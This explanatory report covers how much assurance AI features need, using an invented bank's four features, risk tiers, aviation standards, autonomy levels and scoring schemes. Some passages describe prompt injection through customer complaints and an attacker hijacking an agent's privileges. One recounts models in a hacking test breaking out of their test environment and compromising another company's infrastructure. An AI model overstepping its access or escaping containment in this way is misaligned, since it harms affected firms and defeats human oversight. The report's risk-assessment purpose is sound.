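# How much assurance an AI feature needs, from summarisation tools to agents that act

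## What AI assurance is and why its amount should vary

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use, so that someone can justifiably rely on it, such as a manager who approves a release, a regulator, or a clerk who acts on its output. The term began in accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The work still resembles an audit, in which someone checks whether the evidence for a claim is good enough.

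How much evidence an AI system needs before release depends on its use. Evidence that is more than enough for a tool that shortens meeting notes is far too little for a system that pays out money. A large company may run both, and much of the practical difficulty is deciding how much evidence to require for each.

### Assurance, testing and compliance

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, takes its most general definition of assurance from an international standard, ISO/IEC 15026-1: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved." Evidence can support a claim only if the claim could turn out to be false. A bank can therefore gather evidence that its summariser omits a recorded decision in fewer than one summary in a hundred, but not that the summariser is good in general.

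Testing supplies part of the evidence. A tester runs the system on chosen inputs, compares the outputs with what they should have been, and reports a number. Someone still has to judge whether the inputs resembled real use, whether the scoring caught the errors that matter, and whether the result is good enough for the people who will depend on it. Some evidence comes from sources other than running the system. The UK government's guide lists six sample techniques, including risk assessment, bias audit and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement). It mentions performance testing only as a frequent part of another of the six, conformity assessment.

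Compliance means meeting a rule, but the rule may not cover the system in question. In April 2026, for example, three US federal regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of banks' models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that announced the change, describes a risk-based approach but excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore follow the guidance fully and have no evidence that its AI agent works. Conversely, a lending model can break the law by using prohibited information even if tests show that it predicts repayment very well.

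### One model, four features

The thing to assure is the feature: one use of AI in one setting, with its users, data, permissions and consequences. Several features may share one model. An invented retail bank, the running example from here on, has four, and all of them run on the same language model:

- a summariser of internal meeting notes, which produces 240,000 summaries a year
- an assistant that answers questions from the bank's 5,000 staff
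- a system that recommends loan offers to customers, 50,000 times a year
- an agent that refunds disputed fees, with 1 million actions a year

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can change things in other systems. If an agent issues refunds, each refund is a downstream action, meaning a change in another system or in the world that follows from an AI output.

Suppose the model gets one output in a thousand wrong in every feature. The bank would then have 240 faulty summaries a year, 50 faulty loan recommendations and 1,000 faulty refund actions. The assistant's total would depend on how often staff use it. Someone who was in the meeting will probably notice a garbled summary. But a faulty refund has already moved money by the time anyone looks, and a faulty loan offer may leave a customer paying for years. Even a correct accuracy figure from the model vendor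 doesn't show how many errors each feature will produce, whether anyone will catch them in time, or how much harm they will do.

The equal error rate is a generous assumption, because a model that copes well with tidy minutes may cope badly with an angry, half-relevant complaint about an overdraft fee. A score from one feature is therefore weak evidence about another. The UK government also holds that the risks of AI depend on the context in which it is used. The bank needs a written context of use for each feature, stating who uses it, on what data, for which decisions, and what it must not do. Before testing, the bank also needs to define what counts as a serious error in that feature, meaning an error that would cause material harm if nobody caught it.

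### Risk before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk of a feature before anyone accounts for its safeguards. NIST's *Inherent Risk* entry takes its wording from a corporate risk-management framework, which defines it as the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management". Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place and someone has shown that they work. Requiring proof that they work makes this definition stricter than the usual one. The versions in NIST's *residual risk* entry require only that an organisation has applied its measures or carried out its responses, but a measure can be in place without working.

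The refund agent's inherent risk is that it could pay the wrong people, or the wrong amounts, up to a million times a year. The bank might cap each refund and send the larger ones to a clerk. The remaining risk depends on whether the cap sits in the payment system, where the agent can't change it, and on whether the clerk reads the cases or merely clicks "approve". The bank needs evidence to establish both. This is the main reason to use inherent risk to decide how much evidence to gather, and residual risk to decide whether to release the agent. If the bank counted the clerk's review as a safeguard from the start, the agent would look fairly harmless and get a light review, which would be unlikely to reveal that the clerk had stopped reading the cases.

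Singapore's financial regulator has built both ideas into its guidelines on AI risk. The proposed version would have firms assess the inherent and residual risk of every AI system by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The regulator adopted the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect in stages in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Unlike the American guidance, they cover generative AI.

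A risk tier is a class of features that must meet the same minimum evidence and approval requirements. Tiers save the bank from negotiating requirements afresh for each feature, and they make it harder for a team in a hurry to get those requirements reduced. The drawback is that two nearly identical features can end up in different tiers.

### Why one rule for everything fails

Few people can judge this evidence, and time they spend on one feature is unavailable for others. Requiring the same check for every output would take too much time for summaries or allow too little for refunds. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the bank required a person to spend one minute checking each output. The summaries would take 4,000 hours a year and the refund actions about 16,700, or roughly ten people working full time. Checking the summaries would add very little, because most readers can already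 tell when a summary of their own meeting is wrong. A minute is also too short to check a refund, which requires reading the customer's complaint, the account history and the fee schedule. If the bank raised the check to ten minutes, the summaries alone would take 40,000 hours a year, and it would make sense to switch the summariser off.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) described the same two failures in a release of 26 May. It argued that companies that apply uniform controls to all their AI agents either restrict simple agents too much, which slows delivery and pushes staff to build tools out of sight, or restrict autonomous agents too little. It predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps found only after incidents in live use. This is an analyst's opinion. The release gives no data behind the 40%, and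 Gartner sells advice on the problem. A month earlier, Gartner (2026) had forecast that an average Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The exact number may be wrong, but with growth anywhere near that, nobody will review every agent closely.

Gartner's remedy is to sort agents into four levels: those that only observe, those that advise, those that act with a person's approval for every action, and those that act on their own. Document summarisers are at the lowest level, with light controls such as limited data access, usage logs and basic testing. Autonomous agents need continuous monitoring, fast rollback and "circuit breakers" that halt them when they cross a threshold. These levels suit the bank's summariser and refund agent. They work less well for the loan recommender, because autonomy is only one of the things that make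 a feature risky. The recommender changes nothing in any system, so it would probably be placed at the "advise" level with tools that draft emails, though a bad loan can hurt a customer far more than a bad email.

Support for proportionate effort extends beyond one advisory firm. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold developers and deployers of AI to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). About 175 came from organisations, nearly half of them in industry. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) reports that commenters "generally support" scaling accountability measures to risk, and the agency itself concluded that risk tiers help keep obligations proportionate. It cites twenty supporters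 as examples, including the engineering body IEEE, Intel, Palantir and a securities-industry association that wanted audits to concentrate on uses such as hiring and lending. One commenter proposed "baseline plus", a minimum standard for every application with further duties for the riskier ones.

Many of those supporters would bear the cost of a strict uniform rule, so their agreement is partly self-interest. It shows that tiering is acceptable to the people who would have to do it, but a consultation cannot establish whether tiering prevents more harm than a uniform rule. NTIA also recorded another proposal, to set duties by how capable a model is. That may suit a government overseeing the developers of the most advanced models, but it does not help the bank, whose four features share one model and would therefore all be in the same tier.

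### A precedent from aviation

Engineers matched the amount of assurance to the consequences of failure long before language models existed. The clearest example is DO-178C (2011), the current version of the standard that aviation authorities use when they approve software in commercial aircraft. According to *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023), the first version dates from 1980, and the 1985 revision introduced the idea of varying the work with how critical each component is.

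A safety assessment determines how a software failure would affect the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. The worst effect sets the level, from A to E, and the developers' confidence that a fault is unlikely does not lower it. Each level has a number of objectives, which are things the developer must show, such as that tests cover every high-level requirement. The totals for Levels A to D in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) match those given by Ribeiro and colleagues.

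| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which verification | Of which need an independent checker | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 43 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 41 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
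| C | Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 62 | 34 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 9 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Level A differs from Level B mainly in who checks the work and how closely. It has only two more objectives, but far more of them need a checker who did not write the item under examination, and the code must be tested much more thoroughly. The equivalent in AI assurance is independent review, in which people who did not build the feature and do not gain from its release examine the evidence. Even at Level E, the developer must justify the classification to the authority. A bank could usefully copy this requirement, since the easiest way to escape scrutiny is to declare a feature harmless.

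Ribeiro and colleagues report that the literature links no significant accident to the use of the standard. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the grading made flying safer, because aircraft are safe for many reasons and there is no fleet with ungraded software to compare them with.

### Where the analogy breaks

The aviation method assumes that someone can write down in advance what the software should do, then trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check them. This tracing fails for machine learning. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that a neural network's behaviour sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can match a given weight to a given requirement. The coverage measures in the last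 column of the table also fail, because a network's code is a short run of arithmetic that every input passes through. In one study they cite, a single randomly chosen test input exercised 100% of the code.

Dmitriev and colleagues still find that a network can meet every objective at Level D. They treat the trained network as a detailed requirement, a kind of document for which Level D sets no objectives, so nobody has to examine the network's insides at that level.

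Regulators have been about as cautious as that result suggests. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, Europe's aviation safety agency will at first refuse machine learning in components at Levels A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration has agreed a means of compliance for a small Level D neural network that suggests cruising altitudes, which the pilot is free to ignore. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it for publication on 31 December 2026.

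That altitude network is an easy case because its training ended before it flew and it replaces a conventional algorithm whose answers can serve as a check. A language model accepts any text and can return any text, and no reference algorithm exists for most of what the bank wants from it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a research review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans on a whole task. It identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but an instruction such as "Refund fees that the bank charged in error" is imprecise before any model translates it.

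*Grading the Graders* (2026) states that complete checking is possible only for properties that can be stated formally. For open-ended questions about the world, sampling can confirm particular answers but cannot prove that nothing was missed. The bank can state exactly that a refund must not exceed the fee, must go to the account that paid it and must not happen twice, and ordinary software can enforce these rules on every one of the refund agent's million actions. But to check whether the agent correctly judges which complaints are justified, the bank can only compare its decisions with those of experienced staff on a sample of disputes, and the sample may lack the kind of complaint that arrives next month.

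## Describing the feature and what could go wrong

The first task is to write a context-of-use statement for each feature, which should fit on one page. If it runs longer, the team is probably describing several features at once. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the drug industry for validating AI agents that help to plan and run clinical trials. Its context-of-use statement has nine useful fields. The table below adds two more, the yearly volume and the definition of a serious error, and fills in all eleven for the bank's summariser as an illustration.

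| Field | Question | Entry for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Who may use it? | Staff who attended the meeting |
| Workflow setting | At what point in their work? | After the meeting, when an attendee asks for a summary |
| Objective | What is it for? | Reminding attendees what they discussed and decided |
| Permitted data | What may it read? | The transcript of that meeting and nothing else |
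| Adjacent systems | What does it connect to? | The meeting recorder, which it reads, and the attendees' shared folder, where it saves the summary |
| Decisions influenced | What will people decide with its help? | Who does which follow-up task, and by when |
| Prohibited uses | What must nobody use it for? | Customer files, staff discipline, formal minutes, input to another system |
| Escalation | When must it stop and hand over to a person? | If the recording is incomplete, it writes no summary and tells the attendee why |
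| Assumed human oversight | Who is supposed to catch errors? | Nobody checks a summary before it goes out, but readers were at the meeting and can open the transcript |
| Yearly volume | How often does it run? | 240,000 summaries |
| Serious error | Which errors would cause material harm if nobody caught them? | Omitting, inventing or reversing a decision that someone will act on |

The objective is the easiest field to write and probably the least useful. The entries on prohibited uses and human oversight matter more because the bank can later discover if they are false. For example, a risk assessment that relied on readers remembering the meeting is wrong if a third of them did not attend.

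Burugupalli and colleagues drew on 113 published sources and interviews with 18 experts, and they tried the method on four cases of their own. They leave open whether two assessors would describe the same system in the same way. The bank could check this with little effort by having two people fill in the first few statements separately. The bank also needs somewhere to keep the finished statements. According to *Singapore*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft of Singapore's guidelines called for an inventory that records the key attributes of a firm's AI. The statement could serve as the inventory entry for each feature.

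### What makes a feature risky

To gauge severity, the bank asks what the worst plausible result would be if an output were wrong and nobody noticed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, illustrates the range with almost exactly the bank's extremes, an agent that executes financial transactions and one that summarises internal meetings. The bank also needs to ask who would bear the harm and whether they chose to rely on the feature. Employees can stop using summaries they find misleading, but a customer who takes on an unaffordable loan may not know that a model picked it.

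The test of reversibility is whether the bank can undo the harm, not just the action. IMDA's easy case is an agent that schedules meetings, since it can reschedule them. Its harder cases are emails to outsiders and anything that creates an obligation, such as a contract. In one of its case studies, Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and how realistic it was for a person to review every step. It then let an agent handle the safest types with no engineer in the loop, subject to regular audits. These include password resets, which Dayos counts as fully reversible. But if the agent lets an impostor into an account, a second reset won't recover whatever the impostor took. Similarly, the bank can reverse a refund by debiting the customer again, but only if the money is still there.

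The chance of detecting an error depends on who would notice it, what evidence they would see, and how soon. Burugupalli and colleagues treat detection mainly as a matter of transparency, meaning that reviewers can find errors more easily if the system records its sources and the tools it used. But someone still needs a reason to open the record. If the refund agent pays a customer too little, the customer will probably complain, but a customer who receives too much may well keep quiet, so the bank's complaint figures would miss many of the overpayments. A borrower who should have seen a cheaper loan is even less likely to notice the error, because the loan never appeared on the screen.

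To assess scale, the bank asks how often the feature runs and how many errors could share one cause. Suppose the refund agent misreads one type of fee that accounts for one in fifty of its actions. At a million actions a year, the agent would make about 1,700 wrong refunds if the bank took a month to notice. A human clerk with the same misunderstanding would handle far fewer cases before a colleague spotted it.

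The summariser looks worse on data sensitivity than on anything else. Internal meetings cover redundancies, takeovers and named customers, so the bank should ask which is the most damaging document the feature could read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. IMDA adds that the risk grows if an agent has persistent memory and can carry sensitive data from one session to the next.

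System access covers what the feature can change and who can write text that it reads. An agent that can only read a database can't corrupt it, but it is exposed to prompt injection if outsiders write some of the material. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. The refund agent has to read complaints, so anyone who can dispute a fee can try this.

Assessors who struggle to grade these factors can borrow wording from the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which describes low, medium and high grades for twelve dimensions of risk. Its grades for reversibility, for example, run from "fully reversible" to "irreversible or cascading". The wording should help assessors agree, but it is coarse in places. An agent that reaches a single internal system gets the lowest grade for reach, even if that system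 is the payment ledger.

### Five levels of autonomy

The eighth factor is autonomy, the extent to which a feature operates without a person's involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels and name each one after the user's role. For a disputed fee at the bank, they would work roughly like this:

1. Operator: the clerk runs the investigation and asks the agent for help with parts of it, such as finding the fee schedule.
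2. Collaborator: the clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the clerk for knowledge it lacks, for instance whether a branch manager may waive this fee. The clerk can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver: the agent investigates, decides and pays. It contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or when an action needs sign-off, such as a refund above a set amount.
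5. Observer: the agent handles every dispute alone. The clerk can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

If the bank sends larger refunds to a clerk, its agent works at level 4. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. So the bank can buy a better model without giving the agent more freedom.

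The autonomy levels don't measure risk. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) points out that the same level of autonomy carries very different risks for easily reversible actions and for financial transactions. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, nevertheless rates the risk of systems that only inform people as "minimal", because they cannot act. The loan recommender can't act either, and it gives good reason to doubt that rating.

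Neighbouring levels can also carry nearly the same risk. For example, Feng and colleagues judge a level 4 agent that can complete a dangerous task after one simple approval to be about as risky as a level 5 agent that can complete it alone.

### What the agent could do if a safeguard failed

The levels describe how people intend the agent to work, which Burugupalli and colleagues call nominal autonomy. They base their risk rating instead on effective autonomy, which covers whatever the agent could plausibly reach through its tools, credentials, network connections and links to other agents if a safeguard failed or an attacker got in.

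Suppose the refund agent's instructions are to refund disputed fees and do nothing else, but the IT department gave it a copy of a payment clerk's login. The agent could then send any payment that the clerk could send, and only a sentence in its instructions would limit it to refunding disputed fees. Reavis regards a written limit of this kind as meaningless if the access exists and no technical control blocks it.

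The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how such a gap can grow. In their scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because these actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

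That case is invented, but in a real one, AI models got much further than anyone intended. Burugupalli and colleagues recount OpenAI's disclosure that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. A refund agent is much less likely to do this because its task doesn't involve hacking. The incident is still a reason not to assume that a barrier will hold just because someone designed it to.

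Burugupalli and colleagues count only "foreseeable" failures towards effective autonomy. Without that limit, every feature would look extremely dangerous, because with enough failures almost anything on a network can reach anything else. Deciding which failures are foreseeable still takes a lot of judgement. One workable reading is to assume that the model follows the worst instruction it could receive and that any one safeguard is off, and then to list what the agent's credentials still allow, leaving out permissions it never had.

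The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank that followed this advice would not build the refund agent, and one that builds it anyway should at least record its reasons.

### Human review as a safeguard to test

Inherent risk is supposed to leave safeguards out, but the autonomy levels include one. Level 4 looks safer than level 5 only because somebody approves the important actions. Liu and colleagues accept this and give their lowest autonomy score to agents that need a person for every action. Burugupalli and colleagues instead record human review as a safeguard and require evidence that it works. One of their cases, a system for epidemiological analysis, gets eight out of ten for autonomy even though people approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report.

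Burugupalli and colleagues have the better argument here, because at this stage nobody has measured whether the clerk stops the bad refunds. They count oversight as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A clerk who sees only an amount and a one-line reason can't tell that the agent never opened the account history. It is just as easy to give the clerk too little time. If one refund action in twenty needed approval, the bank would have 50,000 approvals a year, and two full-time clerks would have about four minutes for each. These figures are also illustrative, but four minutes is not long for the reading each case requires.

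Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as the agent improves. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. It suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. Until the bank has such figures, it should write "a clerk approves refunds above the limit" in the list of safeguards and leave the inherent risk unchanged.

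### Following an output to its last consumer

A feature's risk also depends on where its output ends up, which may be far from the person who asked for it. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions, for example, apply to a summary of client information that an officer uses to decide eligibility for a programme, but not to a summary of an unclassified news article for team members, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The rules apply even when the officer makes the final decision.

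The bank traces an output by asking who or what receives it next, whether the recipient can see the source, and what happens as a result. It repeats these questions until the output goes no further. Suppose staff meet to discuss a customer's disputed fee and decide to wait for the branch's records, but the summary has them agreeing to waive it. An attendee who reads the summary will probably notice the error and can check the transcript.

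Now suppose someone pastes the summary into the customer's complaint file. Four months later, a complaints handler who wasn't at the meeting and can't see the transcript writes to the customer that the bank has agreed to waive the fee. Or the refund agent reads the file and pays. The text is identical each time, but the error now affects a customer, is harder to reverse and is no longer seen by the people who were likely to catch it. IMDA describes a similar chain in a supply business, where one invented stock figure results in later orders that are far too large or too small.

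The original statement for the summariser prohibits both uses. If the bank wants summaries in complaint files, that is a second feature and needs its own statement and risk assessment, even though the software is the same. The bank also needs to trace where the staff assistant's answers go, since a clerk may repeat one to a customer within seconds. A diagram of connected systems won't show this, or much of the copying and pasting, so someone has to ask the staff how they use the output.

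The Canadian test is a good prompt, but it is too narrow for a bank because it leaves out automated cost calculations based on published prices. A mistake in one of these calculations could affect many refunds.

### The four features compared

The table gives illustrative profiles of the bank's features, without counting any safeguards. Each feature is safer in some respects and riskier in others. Even the summariser, for example, handles some of the bank's most sensitive conversations.

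| Factor | Meeting summariser | Staff assistant | Loan recommender | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Low: a missed or mistaken task | Moderate: staff follow a wrong procedure | High: an unaffordable or unfairly chosen loan | High: money goes to the wrong person or in the wrong amount |
| Who bears it | Staff | Staff, and customers they advise | Customers | Customers and the bank |
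| Reversibility | Easy: correct the summary | Easy until someone acts on the answer | Hard once the customer has borrowed | Partial: the bank may not recover the money |
| Chance of detection | High: readers attended the meeting | Mixed: people ask because they don't know | Low: customers can't see what the model left out | Low for overpayments, higher for underpayments |
| Scale | 240,000 summaries a year | 5,000 staff | 50,000 recommendations a year | 1 million actions a year |
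| Data sensitivity | High: confidential meetings | Moderate: internal policies and procedures | High: income, debts and account history | High: account history and complaints |
| System access | Reads transcripts, saves summaries | Reads internal documents | Reads customer records, shows offers | Reads customers' messages, makes payments |
| Nominal autonomy | Operator: works on request | Operator: works on request | None: the customer decides | Approver: a clerk signs off larger refunds |
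| Effective autonomy | Could expose any meeting it can open | Could reveal any document it can open | Could show unsuitable offers to many customers | Could make any payment its login allows |
| Last consumer | An attendee, if staff respect the prohibited uses | Sometimes a customer | The customer | The customer's account |

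## Assigning a risk tier

A feature can rate high on one factor and low on another, so the bank needs a rule for combining the factors into a single tier. Published methods add points, multiply or take the worst factor. The choice matters because the summariser ranks at the bottom of one of the scales described below and probably at the top of another.

### Adding points

Before a Canadian federal department automates an administrative decision, such as who qualifies for a benefit, its staff must fill in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version has 65 questions about risk, covering six areas, and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures meant to control the risk.

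| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The level depends on the score as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Mitigation answers lower the risk score only if a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), in which case it takes 15% off the score.

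Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system is at Level II. Any score from 87 to 99 drops a level in the same way. A system could even score 149 points, 88% of the maximum, and still fall below Level IV.

The deduction for safeguards can lower the level, and so reduce the evidence the department must produce, before anyone has shown that the safeguards work. Many of the mitigation questions ask only whether a process exists. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), a legal analysis, also finds it unclear how the risk and mitigation scores combine, and says some of the scores appear contradictory.

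Adding points also gives the worst harms too little weight, so a complicated system that does little harm can outrank a simple one that does severe harm. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, whose effects on people's rights, health and finances are severe, lasting and irreversible, would earn all 52 impact points. That is 31% of the total and only Level II, officially "moderate impact". A real system would pick up points elsewhere, but even all 8 decision points would bring it only to 36%. Full points for data, system and algorithm come to 87, which is Level III even without any impact points.

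The Secretariat instructs staff who don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer the less the team knows about it. A team that doesn't know whether a decision is reversible gets the same score as a team that has checked that it is. Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live. The second round partly remedies the problem, because they should know more by then, but the first result guides their work while they build the system. The bank would do better to give an unknown answer to a risk question the highest score until somebody finds out.

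The points are a matter of judgement. Officials told the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that they set each question's points by weighing its importance against that of the other questions (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

### Two published assessments

Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can see how the scoring works. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a machine-learning model that sorts a backlog of old employment-insurance claims awaiting recalculation. The department has received about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "unchanged" cases so that officers can focus on the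 rest.

The system scored 30 risk points, and its 29 mitigation points were too few to earn a deduction. This places it at Level I, which requires no peer review. The department probably used an earlier Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat scale with a maximum of 126. If so, the system scored 23.8%, and three more points would have put it at Level II. Eighteen of the 30 points came from the data questions. The questions about effects on rights, dignity, health and economic interests added one point each, the score for "little to no impact".

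Some of the answers are hard to accept. The department said the worst case was a claimant who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged, yet it expected little or no economic impact. In support, it reported that the model "accurately identifies" unchanged claims at a rate of 90%. If this means that 90% of the closed cases really are unchanged, the other 10% are not, and some of those claimants should have received more money. If it means that the model finds 90% of the unchanged cases, we can't tell from it how many closures are wrong. Officers spot-check closed cases at random and recalculate a claim if the claimant enquires, but claimants who don't know they were underpaid have little reason to enquire.

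The department's explanations are no better. When asked why the effects on rights would be small, it wrote a paragraph about easing officers' workload, and it pasted the same paragraph under dignity and privacy. It said the system interfaces with other IT systems, which added four risk points, but later said the system has no connection to any other system, which earned a mitigation point. No scoring rule can correct for answers like these, but publishing them lets outsiders find the problems.

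*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of another Canadian system, which sorts visitor visa applications. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse. The immigration department placed it at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The paper compares this assessment with Reddit posts in which applicants described waits of nine months, an urgent job offer and parents who might miss the birth of a grandchild. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts concerned visitor visas, and the posts can't establish that the sorting system caused any of these problems. But they describe hardships, especially from waiting, that are easy to overlook if only the department answers the assessment's questions.

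The format makes this worse. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long explanation, and *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the form for opening with subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are "very high". The officials who run the process told Kaye that the assessments vary in quality and that, in their experience, they improve when lawyers and subject specialists join the IT staff, who often used to do the work alone.

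### Taking the worst factor

One way to avoid diluting a high score is not to add the scores together. In ARC, the framework from Liu and colleagues, assessors score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of twelve factors. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, as does the highest level of autonomy, on the principle that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

Assessors also average the twelve scores, which is meant to separate low risk from medium, but only the highest score affects the result. An agent is low-risk if every factor scores 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. If every factor scores 1, the average is always 1, so the first threshold is redundant. The second is too, because the average can reach 1.5 only if at least one factor scores 2 or more, which already rules out the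 low tier.

This makes the tier depend heavily on how each factor is defined. ARC's "blast radius", the scale of potential harm, is high for anything "enterprise-wide or public-facing". Suppose the bank builds a tool that tells any employee when the canteen is open. It reads one timetable, has no memory and can't change anything, but the whole company uses it. It would go in the top tier alongside self-driving cars, where the recommended controls include third-party validation and continuous monitoring.

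All four of the bank's features would probably fall in the top tier. The summariser and the loan recommender would qualify because of their data, the assistant because it serves all 5,000 staff, and the refund agent because it makes payments. The bank would again have one rule for everything. Liu and colleagues place four of their seven example types of agent in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom.

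The method can also be too lenient, because a single score that is too low may be enough to keep an agent out of the top tier. One of the seven examples is an agent that carries out purchases and payments. By ARC's definitions, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, but Liu and colleagues give this agent a 1, the score for read-only tools. They rate it medium, one tier below a question-and-answer tool that reads regulated data. They add that medium is arguably the lowest possible tier for any customer-facing transaction agent, and that extra capabilities would easily raise it.

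Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too restrictive. They reply that early warnings give developers time to build protections, and that products built without regard for governance will not survive once the rules become binding. Those are fair reasons to be strict about payments or surgical robots, but not about the canteen tool, which poses no serious harm. Severe harm to a person should be enough on its own to set the tier, but it makes much less sense to give all twelve factors that power.

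### Multiplying, with floor rules

VITAL, the drug-industry method from Burugupalli and colleagues, combines a score with a few overriding rules. Assessors start by placing the system on a ten-step ladder, before they count any safeguards:

- Steps 1 to 3: retrieving information, summarising it, or pointing out patterns in it
- Step 4: applying fixed rules
- Steps 5 and 6: making recommendations, with step 6 for those that adapt to context
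- Step 7: carrying out pre-approved actions
- Step 8: planning how to reach a goal and carrying out the steps
- Step 9: trading off several goals against each other
- Step 10: changing its own decision rules over time

A system that falls between two steps can get a half-step. The assessors then multiply the step, A, by three numbers to get the risk score, R:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

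The reversibility multiplier is 1 if people can easily undo the result, 1.25 if they can partly undo it, and 1.5 if it is hard to undo. The transparency multiplier uses the same three values and rises as the system's workings become harder to explain and contest. Patient impact is 1 for none, 1.25 for indirect effects, 1.5 if the system affects who is eligible for a trial, and 3 for direct care or safety-critical actions. A score below 5 is low, 5 to just under 10 is moderate, 10 to just under 20 is high, 20 to just under 35 is very high, and anything above 35 is critical.

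A floor rule sets a minimum tier regardless of the score. VITAL needs floor rules for systems such as a tool that summarises patients' records for the doctors treating them. Because summarising is so low on the ladder, the tool could score as low as 2 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 6, which is only moderate. But a patient multiplier of 3 makes a system at least very high under the floor rules, so the tool moves up two tiers. A multiplier of 1.5 makes a system at least high, and a multiplier of 3 combined with step 7 or above makes it critical.

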